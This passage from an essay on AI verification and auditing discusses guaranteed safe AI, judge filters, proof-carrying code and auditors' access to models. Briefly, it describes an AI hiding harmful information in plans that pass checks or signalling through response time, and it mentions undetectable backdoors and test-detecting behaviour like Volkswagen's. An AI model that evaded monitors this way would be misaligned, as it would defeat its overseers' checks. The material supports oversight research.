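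The proof about queries does not fit Agarwal's own definition of a verifier, which receives the system and not just its outputs. In Agarwal's running example, a classifier with one parameter θ takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input below 0.04 or above 0.06, so a verifier that sends no query in between cannot tell them apart. But a verifier with full inspection can read θ. Even a verifier limited to queries could try the input 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal avoids this problem in the lower bound on how many aligned systems a verifier must reject by choosing the threshold after the verifier has chosen its queries.

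Agarwal also claims that the limit on queries would remain if P equalled NP. The limit is real for an auditor who can only send queries, but in that case it would disappear with full inspection, because a polynomial-time algorithm could check a ReLU network against a linear specification on all of its infinitely many inputs. The conflict between the three properties does not depend on this limit, since the NP-hardness argument already rules out having all three. Gumbau Mezquita derives the same conflict for finite hardware from complexity theory alone.

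Agarwal states the hardness theorem for "any non-trivial alignment property", which is too broad. For example, outputting a positive number when every input is 0 is a non-trivial property, since some networks do it and others do not, but a single run can check it. The theorem holds for specifications that include the hard linear ones.

Neither theorem supports the title. Together they rule out a fast procedure that certifies every aligned system, but a particular system may still have a certificate that anyone can check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal to support a pessimistic conclusion, but concedes that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

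Agarwal's scheme is more useful as a guide to practical methods.

| What the user gives up | A working method | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Branch and bound | A correct answer for all inputs, if the search finishes |
| Coverage | Bounds over a limited region | A proof for that region only |
| Soundness | Random testing | A limit on the failure rate, with some chance of approving a bad system |

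Branch and bound is practical for small networks, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance. Agarwal tested the method that gives up coverage by training a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Simple upper and lower limits on each unit proved that it did so for up to 49% of the region. The result was inconclusive from 64% upwards, and for the whole region the guaranteed minimum output was only 0.0002.

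Agarwal attributes the shortfall to the limit on queries, but loose bounds are enough to explain it. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could settle the question by solving small linear programs, one for each region. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may not meet the specification everywhere.

If a tester draws 2,995 inputs at random and sees no failure, they can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs, because a system that failed once in 1,000 would pass this test less than 5% of the time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a car which drives a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This is optimistic, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of a clean record.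 Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles. The paper also notes that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars, in which case the earlier record would no longer apply. A failure rate estimated from random inputs also doesn't apply when someone chooses inputs to make the system fail.

### Building systems that are easier to verify

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people who design their own software for verification don't need to verify general software. He was replying to people who cite the halting problem, in the discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*.

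A designer can use a *total* language, in which every program halts. Such a language might allow a loop only if the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop begins. The Linux kernel applies a similar rule to small add-on programs in a format called eBPF, loading one only after a built-in checker confirms that it will stop and stay within its permitted memory. The checker also rejects some harmless programs.

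Some useful programs cannot be written in a total language, even though they always halt. Suppose a total language could express its own interpreter, RUN(p, x), which returns whatever number program p returns on input x. A programmer could then write a program d that takes the text of any program p and returns RUN(p, p) + 1. Given its own text, d would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. So the language cannot express RUN, although RUN always halts. This limit matters little for a valve controller, but it matters for a system built to run other people's code.

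Proving that a program halts also does not show that it is safe. For any Turing machine M, one can write a program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and opens valve 3 if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, and it opens the valve on some input if and only if M halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program in a typical total language, whether it ever opens the valve.

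Another approach is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. The programmer ships the program with a proof that it meets the recipient's safety rules, so the recipient only has to check the proof, not find it. AI models have made such proofs much easier to write, but somebody still has to be able to state the rules. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives two that a proof could cover: a program never writes outside its memory, and it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter doubts that anyone could state the rule that a program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, because the statement would have to describe all those servers.

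In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose constructing AI systems from a finite set of models and operations with a proven property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Their simplest case is a feedforward network, which halts because it has a finite number of layers and each layer halts. Many safety properties are harder to preserve when components are combined. For example, two insulin pumps that each deliver at most ten units can together deliver twenty.

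Designers can guarantee more than halting by adding a filter. A *judge* program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fallback that the judge accepts. If the network and the judge both always halt, the whole system meets the judge's specification on every input, whatever the weights are, so nobody has to inspect the network. The filter requires extra computation and produces some useless answers. A chatbot can decline to answer as its fallback, but a self-driving car at speed may have no single action that is safe in every situation. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge. Nobody knows how to do that for a requirement such as "not misleading".

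A software agent that calls a model in a loop may never stop, even though each call does. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. It suggests about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. Its example of a tractable limit is 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

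A time limit rules out longer tasks, as they acknowledge, and does not prevent harm before the deadline. A judge that sees one output at a time may also approve every part of a harmful plan. They state that once halting is decidable, alignment and other properties become decidable too. This claim is correct for their networks, whose inputs have a fixed size, but the valve program shows that it fails when inputs can be of any length. They also state that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be found misaligned.

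A learned component can meet some of these restrictions. For example, a final step that caps the dose at ten units works whatever the network's weights are. For richer properties, a program may be able to replace the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the Python code, so users have the guarantee only if they run that code instead of the network.

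Training can also help to find a proof. A *Lyapunov function* gives every state of a controlled system a number that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. If a heating controller reduces the temperature error by a tenth every minute, the square of the error is such a function, because it falls by 19% every minute. For systems too complicated to analyse by hand, researchers can train a second network as the function. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann expects checking such a certificate to take far less work than finding it. The checker still has to confirm that the number falls in every state, which is another question about all inputs, so the saving is greatest when the second network is small.

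### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a proposal called *guaranteed safe AI*. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

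Suppose an AI system proposes how to switch the lines of a power grid. The world model would cover how the grid responds, how likely different levels of demand are, and possible events of unknown probability, such as sabotage. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. A *gatekeeper* would carry out a plan only if the verifier approved it. The AI system could be a network that nobody understands, because the gatekeeper checks the plan and not the network's weights.

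In the most detailed critique, Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, so it can at best guarantee something about a simplified model of the world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. A guarantee would also need detailed data about the starting conditions and a formal definition of harm. On this view, the world model and the specification most need verifying, but no proof can verify them. Observation cannot fully confirm a model either, though it can refute one.

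Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One suggested use of guaranteed safe AI is to ensure that DNA synthesis machines cannot produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says a model good enough for this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann's main reply to these critics, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model of a car might assume only that the brakes slow it by at least 3 metres per second squared. This is true on dry roads and most wet ones, so a proof based on it covers both. A car travelling at 24 metres per second would have to keep 96 metres clear, although it could stop in 48 metres if it braked at 6 metres per second squared. On ice the assumption may be false, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

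Ammann treats viruses in the same way. A checker would model whether any of a virus's proteins could interact with proteins on the surface of human cells and let the virus in, without simulating a human body. Rejecting every virus that could enter would also block some useful gene therapies. The guarantee would cover only harm that begins with entry into a cell, and the checker would need a reliable model of how the proteins interact. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a much simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the machine would make nothing else. A program can easily check whether a sequence is on the list, but the board would still have to make the hard judgement about what is safe.

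Monitoring provides a second defence. If observations depart from the world model's predictions, the system can switch to a simpler and more cautious controller. In one design, the advanced controller may act only while the cautious one could still bring the system back to safety. Suppose the car is 50 metres from an obstacle and needs 48 metres to stop. In the next tenth of a second it will travel 2.4 metres, leaving only 47.6, so the emergency brakes have to take over now. The advanced controller can be an unverified network because the check covers only the next moment, but the check still depends on the stopping distance being correct.

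Some critics worry that a clever AI system could hide harmful information in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution exists. The system could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. A commenter on Ammann's post asks what fraction of economically valuable work has a unique, provable solution. Another notes that the system's response time could also carry information.

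The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the proposal does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can include probabilities. Ammann does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify, and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to narrow, well-understood areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also asks why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring. A guarantee that depends on a model does need it, because monitoring can detect that the model is wrong. But if monitoring is needed, Dickson is right that the proof alone does not make the system safe.

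Some researchers hope to learn the world model, which would reduce the work of writing it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model they can analyse formally and refine it as they act. The learned model's errors would still need a limit that holds outside the training data.

The British programme has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, set it up in 2024 to show that gatekeepers work and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through them. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for this because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme was concentrating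 on verified software, beginning with cybersecurity. Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects the specifications and assumptions to become the main things people have to check.

### Do auditors need the source code?

Governments use software to assign visas and count votes, and banks use it to approve credit. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that rules for overseeing human decision-makers work badly for such systems. In the full version, a law review article published the following year, they argue that disclosing source code, as many lawyers had urged companies and agencies to do, is often neither sufficient nor necessary.

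Publishing source code is not sufficient, because code can be hard to analyse and the published program may not be the one that made the decision. In *Trust But Verify* (2017), Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll added an argument from computability. They argued that the law should require designers to build software that others can check, since no method can test every program for a given property. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem gives it little support, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs and a credit-scoring program that reads forty answers and always stops is not one. There are better, practical reasons for the recommendation. For example, the code does not show what data the developers trained a model on or where its random numbers came from.

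Disclosure is not always necessary because cryptography can establish some facts without it. One of the article's examples is the lottery that the United States uses to award some immigrant visas. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results after a programming error had picked most of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. An agency could prove that it ran such a lottery properly in three steps:

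1. Before the draw, it publishes a *commitment* to its program and to a secret random number. This is a short code, calculated from both, that reveals neither but prevents the agency from changing them later.
2. After applications close, it combines the secret number with one that officials generate in public, for instance by rolling dice.
3. It sends each applicant the result with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed program produced this result from the applicant's data and the combined number, and reveals nothing else.

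An applicant can then be confident that the agency fixed the rules in advance and followed them, even though the program stays secret. Designers have to plan for this before the system makes any decisions, because the agency must commit to a rule before using it. The proof does not show that the rule is fair. Legal scholars who responded to the article pointed out that discrimination often comes from data and wider social processes, so auditors must also examine the results. An agency could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its program never does a particular thing, but only if it already had a proof of that.

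Internal access can reveal things that outside tests miss. Volkswagen's engine software detected when a car was in an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Road measurements exposed the discrepancy, and researchers who analysed the software in 2017 found the code responsible.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for internal access to AI models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). One benefit is speed. An auditor who has the weights can use one backward pass through the network, which takes about as long as two ordinary runs, to calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output. With queries alone, the auditor would have to change the inputs one by one. For VGG-16, the largest image classifier in the verification competition, that means more than 150,000 runs for every step of a search for counterexamples.

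The auditor can also alter the model. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, a little further training on examples of compliance may show whether the model still has the knowledge. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These records might show that the test questions were in the training data. If the developer supplies them honestly, they could even expose a backdoor that is undetectable from the weights. An auditor who approves a model because these methods found nothing gives up soundness, just as a random tester does.

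### What access do auditors have?

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right of access to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate risks on a European scale. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. (An API is an interface through which other software sends queries to the model.)

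The Article does not mention weights, although "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. For a language model, access to the weights matters more than access to the source code, which may be a short program that could run many different sets of weights. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

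In the autumn of 2026 two companies also agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises or systems as insiders. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station in banks. They may examine much more than a released model's answers, but how much depends on what Anthropic opens to its own employees. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

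OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each may examine what is within the scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Readers of these reports also need to know that the model on sale is the one the evaluators examined. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights when an assessment begins, and an evaluator with access could later confirm that the developer was still using them. To convince a customer without access, the developer would have to prove that each answer came from those weights, which is possible in principle but adds a great deal of computation for a large language model.
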